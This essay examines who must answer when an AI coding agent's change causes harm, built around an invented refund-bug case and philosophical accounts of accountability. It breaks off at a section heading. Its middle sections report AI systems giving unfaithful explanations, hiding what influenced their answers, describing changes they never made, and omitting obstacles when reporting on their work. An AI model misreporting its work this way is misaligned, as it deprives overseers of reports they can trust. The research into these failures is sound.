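# Accountability and answerability when people work with AI agents

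## What accountability and answerability mean in an organisation

Accountability is a relation in which someone owes an account of their conduct to others, who may question it, judge it and impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces the word to bookkeeping in Norman England, where in 1085 William I required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Now it is officials who account to citizens. In firms, hospitals and government offices, accountability determines who must explain a decision and who bears the results. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over several steps, such as writing a change to a program and submitting it. Agents complicate accountability because the person who approves the work has to explain it if it goes wrong, despite not having done it themselves.

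An invented case makes this concrete. At an online retailer, a product manager asks an AI agent to change the code that decides refunds, so that it turns down claims made more than 30 days after delivery. The agent writes the change and an engineer approves it on Friday afternoon. But the new code counts the 30 days from the order date, and over the weekend it wrongly refuses 4,000 refunds to customers whose parcels were slow to arrive. Five parties had a part in this:

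- the product manager, who set the task;
- the engineer, who was the reviewer, the person who examines a draft and accepts or refuses it;
- the head of payments, who is the process owner, with authority to decide how refund work runs and what an AI agent may do in it;
- the retailer, which is the deployer, the organisation that put the AI system to work;
- the AI company that sells the agent, which is the provider.

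### From task to merge

Programmers rarely edit a live product directly. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) describe the usual path for a coding agent. Someone assigns it a written task. The agent creates a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't change the main code, writes the new code there, and saves it under its own name in labelled steps called commits. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it becomes part of the product. Up to this point the work is a draft and does not affect customers.

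The engineer's side has three steps, which people often treat as one. Reviewing means reading and judging the lines of code that changed. Approving means formally accepting the draft, which the platform records. Merging makes the change part of the product, and once the retailer deploys the merged code, it uses that code to decide real claims. Many teams set their platform to block a merge until someone has approved the change, but the platform records an approval even if the engineer barely reviewed the code.

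### Bovens's definition, part by part

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is the person or body entitled to the account, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a professional tribunal.

Suppose the engineer is the actor and the head of payments is the forum. On Monday the engineer must explain what happened and justify her decision to approve the draft. Bovens would not count this as accountability if she could choose whether to say anything. The head of payments can ask whether she tried the code on a late parcel, and may then judge the review careless or good enough. The engineer might be reprimanded, lose her right to approve changes to refund code, or face no consequences.

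After a single failure, several parties may each have to account for different conduct, and it is easy to misidentify what each must account for. The engineer did not write the faulty line, so she has to account for approving it. The product manager has to account for the wording of the task and the decision to give it to an agent. The head of payments is the forum in one conversation and the actor in the next, when the board asks why a single approval was enough to change how the firm pays customers back. The retailer has to account for how it treated its customers, and the provider for how it built and described its product.

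Some scholars define accountability as reporting, justifying and debate, but Bovens sides with those who also require consequences. He argues that the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes them, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to the harsher "sanctions" because forums also reward people, and because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still get redress for a complainant. On this view, publishing the agent's activity log would not make the retailer accountable, because openness alone puts nobody in particular in a position to question and judge. A setting that stops agents from merging their own work isn't accountability either, because it controls them in advance and an account comes after the fact.

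Bovens wrote about public bodies, but two of the difficulties he describes also apply to firms. One is the problem of many eyes, in which a court, an auditor and a customers' association apply different standards to the same conduct and may reach different verdicts. The other is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can respond to this second problem in four ways. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, as a court would probably do with the retailer. It can have the most senior person, here the head of payments, answer for everyone and leave the firm to question its own staff. It can pick any member of the team to answer for the whole team, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt. Or it can judge each person by what they actually contributed, which he thinks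 is the fairest approach, though the forum must be able to find out what that was.

Writers on AI have largely kept this definition. Andrew Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, restates it as a forum's ability to request information, discuss it and impose sanctions. Writers differ more on what "answerability" means. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, uses the word for the whole of Bovens's relation. More often it means only the part in which someone is properly asked for their reasons and owes a reply.

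### One kind of responsibility or three

Philosophers use the same words to ask when it is right to hold a person morally responsible. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, David Shoemaker (2011) argued that everyday moral practice contains three kinds of responsibility. Matthew Talbert (2016) sets out the developed version in his review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. Attributability concerns character. An action shows what someone is like, and others admire or disdain them for it. Answerability concerns judgement, so it makes sense to ask why the person did this instead of something else. Accountability concerns regard for others, and anger is a fitting response to poor regard.

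Shoemaker supports the distinction with cases of people who are responsible in one of the three senses but not another. A psychopath who cannot see other people's interests as reasons may deserve disdain for cruelty, yet not be answerable for the judgement behind it. It may be inappropriate to criticise an adult with a mild intellectual disability for poor moral judgement, but still fair to demand that she feel what she has done.

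Angela Smith (2012), in a reply to Shoemaker also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Part of her argument uses two stories about a married couple from Shoemaker's paper. In one, George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has several affairs and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker sees only answerability in the first story and accountability in the second. Smith sees the same kind of responsibility in both, though George's failing is much more serious in the second. She then changes the first story so that Martha finally snaps at George about the carnations. George and his conduct haven't changed, so it would be odd if he had now become responsible in a new sense.

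Smith also denies that attributability is a kind of responsibility. If people were responsible for any trait that explains their attitudes and behaviour, they would be responsible for obsessive-compulsive disorder. But nobody calls a person with that disorder a coward for being unable to leave the house, and Smith explains this by saying that the person is not answerable for it.

Smith seems right about George. She says less in her reply about people with impaired judgement, who are Shoemaker's better evidence. The dispute remains open. Shoemaker's (2020) survey of the field, *Responsibility*, lists theories with one, two or three kinds of responsibility and finds no agreement even on what the theories are meant to explain.

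An organisation doesn't need to settle this dispute, but it should notice that Shoemaker and Bovens mean different things by "accountability". In Bovens's sense, the engineer is accountable if the head of payments can make her explain what she did and she may face consequences. Shoemaker's sense concerns whether she deserves anger, which is a separate question. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper on supervising AI agents, says that the person in charge first owes an answer and can be blamed only if that answer neither justifies nor excuses what happened. Smith holds that people are answerable for many unintentional omissions, because what someone fails to notice often reflects what they thought worth their attention. If the engineer skimmed the draft, "I didn't see it" is a poor answer, because she can still be asked why she thought skimming was enough.

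### Causes, penalties and technical explanations

Causing a harm does not by itself make someone answerable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but their moral responsibility for it is still in doubt. Similarly, the fact that the faulty refund code caused 4,000 refusals does not settle who should answer for them.

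Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be answerable for a harm without being at fault. Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against harms of that type, even if they did nothing wrong. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. Shoemaker says the driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects no judgement of his. Kiener replies that the driver would wrong the family by dismissing the death as bad luck, because he owes them an acknowledgement and an account of the care he took, and they have a right to ask for it.

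Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but concedes that the argument is not conclusive. The difference between Kiener's view and Shoemaker's matters if the engineer reviewed the draft properly and still missed the error. Kiener's test would make her answerable for the refusals if her approval counts as a cause of them, while on Shoemaker's view she might have to answer only for the approval. The retailer can settle the practical question with a rule, since an employer may require a reviewer to give an account whichever view is right.

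Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or a duty to compensate, and it can exist without fault or a duty to explain. Under strict liability, as Kiener notes, proof that someone took due care makes no difference, whereas the careful driver can avert blame by showing it. The retailer may have to pay 4,000 customers what it owes them even if everyone who handled the change can fully justify what they did, and it could pay them without explaining why the problem happened. Michael Da Silva's *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (2024), a paper on harms for which nobody seems fully responsible, also distinguishes being morally responsible for a harm from being the person ultimately expected to take responsibility for it. A head of payments who resigns because custom requires it may have done nothing blameworthy.

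Technical explainability is the ability to say how a system arrived at its output. A programmer could trace the wrong refusals to one line that reads the order date, and with more effort the provider might say something about why its model produced that line. Both explanations would give causes, whereas answering for conduct means giving the reasons that seemed to count in its favour. Smith illustrates the difference with the question "Why are you so short?", which can only be a request for causes, because nobody can justify their height. Answering for conduct need not be sophisticated. Kiener thinks the lorry driver may say enough by explaining that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

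### Delegation between people, and to software

Workplaces have long had rules about answering for someone else's work, and those in nursing are unusually clear. The Royal College of Nursing's *Accountability and delegation guide*, for UK staff, defines delegation as transferring authority to a competent person to perform a specific task in a specified situation. The nurse who delegates stays accountable for the decision to delegate and for the task. Under the professional code, the nurse must delegate only what the other person is competent to do, provide supervision, and confirm that the result meets the required standard.

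The person who accepts the task takes on duties too. The guide lists ten questions for them to answer first, including whether they have the skills and the time, and requires a yes to every one before they accept. If a patient comes to harm, the regulator reviews the decisions of both the person who delegated the task and the person who accepted it.

In one of the guide's cases, a nurse on a night shift took a two-hour break and left a colleague in charge of her patients. When she returned, she found one of them unresponsive, and the patient died. The colleague said she had delegated the observations to a support worker, who admitted in interview that he or she had done none. The disciplinary panel found that the colleague had taken no steps to make sure they were done. The first nurse had also failed to ensure that delegated checks took place, and had dishonestly recorded vital signs that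 nobody had monitored. Both nurses lost their registration.

Courts have treated supervisors similarly. *Responsibility, in contrast to authority, may not be delegated* (NYPPL, 2011), a note on New York public employment law, describes the case of a supervisor named Dougherty, who repeatedly said that he had passed the tasks to an assistant. The court held that this did not relieve him of responsibility.

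Bovens describes the general pattern as a chain. Authority passes down from voters to parliament, then to ministers and civil servants, and accounts pass back up. Everyone in the middle is therefore both an actor, who gives accounts to those above, and a forum, which receives them from those below.

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) compares giving work to an AI agent to management by delegation, in which a manager sets goals and constraints and leaves the method to staff. Staff need enough skill, feedback on results and some freedom to decide, and an agent can meet these conditions reasonably well. Definitions of delegation differ on what is transferred. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegation that went wrong, mentions only the transfer of authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes responsibility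 and accountability in the transfer, which makes sense when the delegate is a person or a firm.

The narrower definition fits the refund case better. The upward half of delegation still applies, because the product manager answers to the head of payments for handing over the task. But the duties that one delegator has in nursing are split between two people here, because the product manager chose and instructed the agent while the engineer was supposed to confirm the result.

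With an AI agent, the subordinate's half of accountability is missing. An agent may stop to ask a question, and it will produce a paragraph of reasons if someone asks about the order date. But it has no registration or job to lose, and no regulator will review its decision to accept the task. A 1979 IBM training slide stated that a computer can never be held accountable. In the hospital, the support worker could be made to say what she had and had not done. The head of payments can question the product manager about the instruction and the engineer about the approval, but neither of them chose the order date.

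## Can an AI system be held accountable?

The 1979 slide said, in capital letters, "A computer can never be held accountable" and, below that, "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". Willison (2025) traces its history in *A computer can never be held accountable*. As far as he can tell, a Twitter user first posted the image in February 2017 and later confirmed that it came from internal IBM training. Someone had found the page among their father's work documents, but a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and could not find it. This is weak evidence against the slide's authenticity, because IBM's branch offices often produced material that never reached the archive.

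IBM now quotes the line on its own website, where Doug Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". Bonderud then asks whether AI should make management decisions and answers "Maybe". Only one person's account supports the date and the author, but the argument can be judged without knowing either.

### The argument in steps

With its missing parts filled in, the argument runs as follows:

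1. To be accountable is to owe others an account of one's conduct and to be open to consequences for it.
2. An AI system can produce an account, but it does not owe one.
3. Nobody can make an AI system bear consequences.
4. Therefore an AI system is not accountable.

The opening premise is a short form of Bovens's definition, under which an accountable party must be able both to owe an account and to bear consequences. An AI system that fails either condition does not meet the definition, so a critic has to show that it meets both.

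The ban on management decisions follows from this only if we add the premise that nothing may make a management decision unless it can itself be held accountable for that decision. Firms routinely break this rule. For example, the retailer's refund program was already accepting and refusing claims by itself before any AI agent edited it. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze (2023) comments on the slide and gives the example of a lender that decides on loans from a credit score. A clerk or a computer could carry out essentially the same procedure.

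A weaker rule is easier to accept: for every management decision, somebody must be accountable. But this rule lets a computer decide, provided that some person or firm can answer for the result. (Whether anyone can, once an agent has done the work, is a separate matter.)

The strict rule seems most appealing when the people affected should be able to argue back. Goetze describes a loan applicant who asks an adviser for reasons, finds them poor and complains to a supervisor or a regulator. An automated system may not accept a fact it was not built to receive, such as that the applicant is a student. This part of the case has weakened since 2023, because an AI agent can read a customer's message about a late parcel and change its answer. Goetze also argues that the applicant gains nothing by blaming a computer and may not know whom to blame instead, and this point does not depend on what the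 system can read.

### Producing reasons and standing behind them

Suppose the head of payments asks the agent why it counted the 30 days from the order date. It might reply that every record had an order date but some had no delivery date. This is a sensible reason, and an engineer might have given the same one.

Standing behind an explanation means accepting a commitment and a risk. An engineer who says she approved a draft because the tests passed commits herself to that reason, so her colleagues can expect her to refuse the next draft that fails. She also takes a risk, because the reason will count against her if it turns out to be false.

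A model's explanation can partly serve the first purpose, since it may correctly indicate what the model would do in a similar case. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects what produced the output, and have found ways to test for this.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, the working acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The design followed a 2025 Anthropic study, for which Young reports rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

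In a second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the working with the answer that a user would see. The paper covers 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. In 55.4% of them, words connected with the hint appeared in the working but not in the answer. In 32.4% they appeared in both, and in 11.8% in neither. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the 89.9% rate in the first paper, left the hint out of its visible answer in 92.5% of cases. The true gap may be smaller, because keyword matching is a crude test. Words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" could turn up by chance in thousands of words of working. Even so, a person who reads only the final answer will often not learn what influenced it.

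A different method gives a more favourable picture. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge, for example, that a patient has heart disease, and explain why. A second model then predicts what the first will conclude about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

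(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ran from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would have helped as much by swapping in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. This advantage, though small, is evidence against the claim in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs.

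Some explanations made prediction worse. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong conclusion. One such case was a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An engineer who did this would be asked to explain why she hadn't followed her principle.

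*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, its two sets of reasoning were almost as similar (96%) as when its answers agreed. GPT-4o was the only model tested whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer.

These experiments used quiz questions and yes-or-no judgements. The evidence on coding agents mostly concerns the simpler matter of whether the agent correctly reports what it did. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. The description clearly failed to match the code in 1.7% of them, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among the mismatches classified by hand, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was describing changes the agent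 had not made. The study's automatic test found only about 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

Newer models still have this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

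### People make up reasons too

The case against AI accountability should not rest on these figures, because people do badly on similar tests. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) reviews psychology research suggesting that people often do not know why they acted as they did. When asked for a reason, they may confabulate, meaning that they sincerely give a reason that was not the real one.

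Vallor and Vierkant imagine a doctor who misses a diagnosis and cannot say why, even in hindsight. The doctor may have no good answer, but both doctor and patient know who has to answer. They add, following Kiener, that someone who hits another person without thinking can recognise the victim's right to demand a reason while having none to offer. In both cases the person has a duty to answer despite being unable to explain.

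People also confabulate when they explain their actions, and they are still held accountable, so unreliable explanations alone do not make AI systems unaccountable. But this does not show that an AI system owes anyone an explanation. If a person can owe an explanation without being able to give one, the obligation is separate from the ability, and an AI system may be able to explain its actions without being obliged to. Improving its explanations would not change that.

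One way to tell who owes an account is to ask who is at fault when it is missing or false. If the retailer requires the agent to explain every change and the explanations stop, the head of payments will speak to whoever configured the agent, or to the provider, because only they can be said to have broken the rule. A similar case arose on a larger scale in September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, lists among the reasons that the model sometimes failed to report accurately what it had and had not done. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the problem to the newspaper, although the model had produced the false reports.

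The philosopher Daniel Tigard has proposed designing AI systems that give better answers to the people they affect. Vallor and Vierkant welcome such systems but object that his proposal treats answering as an exchange of information. A customer who was wrongly refused a refund may already understand the bug that caused the refusal and still want someone to apologise and correct the mistake.

### Punishment and vulnerability

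Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) is a well-known defence of the claim that nobody can make an AI system bear consequences. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender, and asks who is responsible. He argues that the machine itself cannot be, because holding someone morally responsible means treating them as a proper target of blame and punishment, and punishment has to be able to make the wrongdoer suffer. In his view, an army can damage or destroy a machine but cannot make it suffer in the way that punishment requires.

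Sparrow argues that a future autonomous weapon that could suffer would defeat its own purpose. Armies want autonomous weapons partly so that they can risk fewer soldiers, but losing a machine that could suffer would matter morally much as a soldier's death does.

If punishment has to hurt, Sparrow is probably right about present systems. But punishment is only one of the consequences that Bovens's definition allows. The engineer who loses her right to approve refund code has faced a consequence, whether or not she minds. Anyone who rules out accountability for AI systems altogether would have to explain why similar measures against an agent should not count as consequences.

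Vallor and Vierkant explain this by asking what such measures are for. They draw on philosophers who hold that people blame each other mainly to make each other more responsible in future, and only secondarily to settle what someone deserves for the past. On this view, being responsible is a skill that people maintain through other people's reactions, much as a mountain biker has to keep riding to stay good at it. Victims feel indignation and wrongdoers feel shame, and both adjust in response.

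This process works only if each side is vulnerable to the other. A patient's health depends on the doctor, and the doctor's reputation, income and peace of mind depend partly on how the patient responds. Software has nothing comparable at stake. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap. They think it matters more than the better-known worry that nobody can fully predict or control AI systems, because people also have limited insight into, and control over, their own behaviour.

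They test the idea by varying a case in which an AI system makes a disastrous diagnostic error. In one version, the professionals who monitor the system work in a large team and never meet patients, so nobody knows who should answer to the injured person. In another, a single doctor invented, built and deployed the system, and treats the patient. This doctor might be equally unable to explain the error, but would plainly have to answer for it.

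Vallor and Vierkant's argument explains convincingly why accountability improves people, but it is less convincing as a test of who is accountable at all. An engineer who felt no shame would still have to explain her actions and could still lose her job. They also treat it as obvious that machines feel nothing. Most people would agree, but the science of consciousness has not settled what feeling depends on. A more modest requirement holds despite these doubts. To bear consequences, a party must have something to lose, and the prospect of losing it must be able to affect how that party acts.

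### Retraining and shutdown

AI systems might seem to meet even this requirement, because a developer can retrain a model that behaves badly, restrict its permissions or shut it down. Training changes a model's conduct in response to results, as a reprimand is supposed to change a person's, and it may work better. The philosopher Dane Leigh Gogoshin argues that being able to follow moral norms reliably is enough to make a machine a responsible agent.

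Vallor and Vierkant reject this. In their view, retraining can give a system better tendencies, but the people who design and regulate it are the ones who understand why those tendencies are better. They borrow an example from the philosopher Per-Erik Milam, in which engineers steer an asteroid away from Earth. Nobody would conclude that the asteroid had become responsible.

The comparison understates what modern AI systems can do, since they can discuss the norms they break. A more practical difficulty is identifying what would bear the consequence. The agent's run at the retailer may have ended soon after it opened the pull request. If the retailer blocks the agent from refund code, this mainly hurts the retailer, which has to find another way to do the work, and the provider, which may lose a customer. If the provider retrains the model, other firms will also use the new version, and most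 of them have never heard of the refunds.

Retraining can therefore serve one purpose of a sanction, which is to prevent the error from recurring. But it gives the 4,000 customers no acknowledgement, and they have no right to demand it.

### The comparison with companies

The best argument that an AI system can be held accountable starts from companies. Courts summon, question and fine companies, even though a company has no feelings of its own and cannot be imprisoned, and hardly anyone thinks this practice is confused.

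Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the world. In earlier work with Philip Pettit, he set three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible. It must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge what is at stake, and control which option it takes. A well-organised company can meet these conditions through its procedures, even if no single employee does. List tentatively concludes that an AI system could meet them too, and might then have limited rights and legal personhood, meaning that the law would treat it as having rights and duties of its own. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers had built them to act as moral agents, or if some arrangement passed liability to someone else.

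Companies are held accountable even though they have no feelings. This defeats the simplest argument against AI accountability, that a thing without feelings cannot be accountable. Anyone who holds that view must also deny that companies can be accountable. Vallor and Vierkant come close to denying this, since they count large corporations among the institutions that already have a vulnerability gap.

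But the comparison also shows what an AI agent lacks. A company can own and lose property, and the law gives it duties in its own name. It continues over time, so a regulator can later check whether it kept its promises. It also acts through people. When the board questions the retailer's conduct, directors and managers attend, understand the complaint, worry about their own positions and can order changes. Few would call a company accountable without such people. List shows that an accountable party need not be human, but he neither shows nor claims that present AI systems have a company's standing.

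### Whether an AI system can deserve blame

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems can already deserve a kind of blame. They compare a human taxi driver, Travis, with a self-driving taxi, Tesber, whose only goal on the road is to maximise profit. Each runs over a man lying in a dark street because stopping would cost money and nobody is watching. Travis is plainly ruthless, and they suggest that the same can be said of Tesber.

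One answer is that Tesber cannot really care, or fail to care, about anything. Altehenger and colleagues respond with a theory that caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. They consider four accounts of desire, and on three of them a machine can have desires. On one of those three, desiring something means having a learning system that treats it as a reward, and many AI systems learn this way. The fourth account ties desire to feeling, and there they claim only that nobody can yet rule out machines having desires.

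Tesber also lacks any desire to avoid killing people, and Altehenger and colleagues hold that this lack explains what it did. Its designers could easily have given it such a desire, and it would then have stopped. Biology prevents toddlers and dogs from having such a desire, which is why Altehenger and colleagues do not blame them as well.

They know that many readers will find the conclusion absurd, and they accept that someone could take their argument as a reason to reject the theories it relies on. Rejecting the reward theory seems worth considering, since it implies that a simple program that learns a computer game already has desires.

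Their conclusion is compatible with the argument about accountability. They are concerned with attributability, the sense in which an action shows what someone is like, and they say explicitly that this kind of blame implies neither deserved punishment nor a duty to explain. A customer might be right to call the refund agent careless, but the agent would still not owe the customer an explanation.

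### An AI system with its own money

If AI systems lack assets, the law could give them some. Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) considers whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. One objection is that an AI could not compensate anyone for its mistakes, and Solum replies that insurance could cover them. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, for the long term, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing damage they caused.

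In the retailer's case, the agent might be registered as a legal person with an insured fund. When the wrong refusals came to light, customers would claim against the fund and receive their money.

This proposal succeeds in one respect, because it shows that the slide's "never" is too strong. The law decides who can own money and be sued, so it could be changed to attach financial consequences to an AI system. The claim that nobody can make an AI system bear consequences is therefore true only under present institutions.

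Customers could claim compensation, but they would not get an explanation. The loss would also pass quickly to whoever pays the premiums, presumably the retailer or the provider. Higher premiums might make them take more care, but the consequences would then affect them and not the agent. If the law limited customers to what was in the fund, the people who chose to use the agent would be better protected from liability than before. Company law has a similar problem with firms that exist mainly to shield their owners from losses.

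### What automation cannot replace

Automating a task means replacing a person's performance with a process that gives an equivalent output, which works when only the output matters. If a program adds up the day's refunds correctly, a clerk doesn't need to. The same is true of most of the work of giving an account. Software can keep the logs, trace the faulty line and draft the incident report. The engineer could even ask an AI agent to write her explanation for Monday's meeting.

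She would still be the one who had to defend it. Being accountable, like being in debt, is a relationship to other people. A bank's computer can pay a debt on the borrower's behalf without becoming the borrower. Similarly, an agent can produce everything that the head of payments asks to see without becoming the one who owes it. Greater accuracy does not remove the difficulty, as Goetze points out, because even very accurate systems sometimes make errors and a correct output can still do harm.

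This claim is narrower than the slide's. It leaves firms free to let computers make decisions. It also depends on what AI systems and institutions are like now, and both could change.

For an AI system to be held accountable, its explanations would need to become more reliable. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes one training method, which compares a model's decision with and without an extra detail in the prompt and rewards the model if its explanation mentions the detail when, and only when, the detail changed the decision. This would make the explanations more useful to a forum, but it would not oblige the system to give them. For that, the system that answers for an action would also have to be the same one that took it, remember what it did, and still exist later so that someone could check whether it kept its word. It would need something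 of its own to lose, and the prospect of losing it would have to affect how carefully it worked.

The institutional changes are at least as large. A law or contract would have to give the system duties in its own name, and some forum would need the right to question it. The system would have to bear enough of the consequences for them to count as its own, without giving its owner a way to avoid paying. The people it harmed would also have to accept its answer as a real one, and no law can guarantee that they would.

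An AI system would need both sets of changes to be held accountable. Giving today's agents legal personhood would mostly create insured funds. A far more capable system with no legal or social standing might fully understand what had gone wrong with the retailer's code, but the customers would still have no claim on it.

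## Does anyone remain answerable for what an AI agent does?

If an AI agent cannot owe anyone an account, a person or a firm may owe one in its place, though some philosophers think that in some cases nobody does. They call such a case a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the debate, quotes a stricter definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. There is a gap if the thing that acted cannot itself be morally responsible, nobody else is responsible for what it did, and a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

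Two parts of this definition clearly apply to the refund case. The agent chose the order date, and an engineer who had written that line herself would have had to answer for it. Whether anybody is responsible for that choice now is still in dispute.

### Matthias's argument

The debate began with Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the common view that people are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. With ordinary machines, we can use this condition to decide whether the user or the maker is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the user control over it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

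People with less control bear less responsibility. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to estimate how hard new ground will be. It gets one estimate wrong and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle was relying on records it had made on Mars. Neither could have predicted or prevented the mistake.

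Matthias thinks programmers lose more control with each advance in programming methods. They can read a conventional program line by line and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers, so its makers can only test it and draw conclusions from its behavior. If a system keeps learning while in use, earlier tests may no longer apply. Such a system also learns by trial and error, so its makers must accept some errors. An agent may also act where its maker cannot see it.

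Matthias argues that if every learning machine came with an expert to check its output, nobody would need the machine. A program that diagnoses lung cancer, for example, is meant for places with no specialist. He also does not expect people to give up learning machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. He concludes that there will be harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

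The argument applies less well to a coding agent than to the Mars vehicle. Although nobody can look inside the model and see which date it will choose, the agent wrote a conventional program, the kind Matthias says people can read and correct. The engineer could have read the line, tested it on a late parcel and rejected the draft before it affected any customer. The gap would be a more serious threat if the retailer let the agent merge its own work, or if agents wrote more code than anyone had time to read.

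Matthias also assumes that responsibility depends on control over the machine's particular actions. In another of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in the building leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. He allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, though some of his critics consider it the main one.

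### Answering for the decision to deploy

Himmelreich describes a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander did not choose those targets and could not have known that the drone would bomb them. But the bombing would not have happened without the order, so the commander did control whether anyone faced the risk.

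To show that this is enough for responsibility, Himmelreich describes a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer cannot control which victim dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Since the killer has bad intentions and the commander may not, Himmelreich adds a second case, in which a mountain rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader meant well and may have decided correctly, but still has to answer for the decision to attempt the rescue.

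At the retailer, the product manager chose to give the task to an agent, and the head of payments allowed agents to edit refund code. Neither could have predicted the order date, but both knew that agents make mistakes. A customer can reasonably ask them why they took the risk.

Himmelreich accepts that the commander answers only for taking the risk, not for the bombing of those particular soldiers. By the same reasoning, a product manager who shows that the risk was small and the precautions sensible has given a full answer, even though nobody has yet answered for the refusals themselves. That seems acceptable for the product manager, who took a general risk, but wrong for the engineer, who had the particular line in front of her when she approved it.

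Some philosophers think we should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that people should welcome some gaps when they would otherwise face a tragic choice. This argument does not help the retailer, because a 30-day refund rule does not involve a tragic choice.

### Existing practices

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices that already cover things that act unpredictably and are not responsible agents. For example, when a dog bites someone, people hold its owner answerable, even though the owner cannot predict every bite and nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible.

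Da Silva explains how this might resolve some apparent gaps. People who have been harmed may want reasons as well as someone to blame, and a person can give reasons even if nobody deserves blame. But he warns that closing one gap can leave another open. An explanation may not satisfy someone who wanted redress.

The dog example also works only because custom already makes the owner answerable. No such custom exists for an AI agent at a retailer, so any of the five parties could claim that another is answerable. Tigard gives good grounds for thinking that people can extend their practices to AI agents, but somebody still has to decide who will be answerable under those practices.

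### The problem of many hands

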